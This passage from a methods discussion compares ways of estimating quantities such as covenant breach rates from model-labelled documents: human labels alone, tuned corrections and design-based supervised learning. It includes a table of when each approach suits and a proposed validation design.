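The small size of the datasets may be part of the reason. None had more than 10,000 texts, and many had fewer than 2,500, so 1,000 human labels often covered a large share of them and left few unlabeled texts for a correction to use. With the economist's covenant pipeline, checking 1,000 of 11,000 filings and applying the tuned correction reduces the variance of the estimated breach rate by 33%. With only 1,500 filings in total, the reduction would be 12%, and weaker models would make it smaller still.

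Wang and Li's results with newer models, described earlier, are more favorable. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities beat human labels alone every time. Their study measured the error in the slopes on three datasets, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about significance across 37 tasks. The results could differ because of the models, the tasks or the scoring.

For now, the choice depends mostly on how many documents people can read and how good the model is.

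| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| People can read enough documents to detect any effect that would matter | Human labels alone |
| The model is poor at the task, or few documents remain unread | Human labels alone |
| The model is accurate and unread documents far outnumber checked ones | A tuned correction or design-based supervised learning |
| The aim is to find ideas to test later on new data | Uncorrected model labels |

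Baumann and colleagues also suggest uncorrected mixtures for replication studies, where missing a real effect may be the greater concern. This seems unwise because, if the original finding was false, such a replication would still report a significant effect about a third of the time. A researcher who wants to miss fewer effects could instead keep the human labels and accept a significance threshold of 10%.

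A direct comparison would need several thousand filings in which people had verified both a factual field, such as debt, and a judgment-based one, such as a covenant breach. Researchers could repeatedly draw 100, 300 or 1,000 of the verified answers, hide the rest, and apply each method with current models. To measure false positives, they could compare small and large companies, removing filings with verified breaches from the group with the higher breach rate until the rates match. The model's errors would still differ between the groups, so any method that failed to correct them would produce a false difference.

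To compare the methods fairly, the researchers should adjust each one to give the same share of false positives before counting missed effects, as Liu did with the agents. They should also report the width of the confidence intervals and how often they contain the true value. If the corrected intervals are narrower than those from human labels alone and still contain the true value 95% of the time, the correction is worth using.
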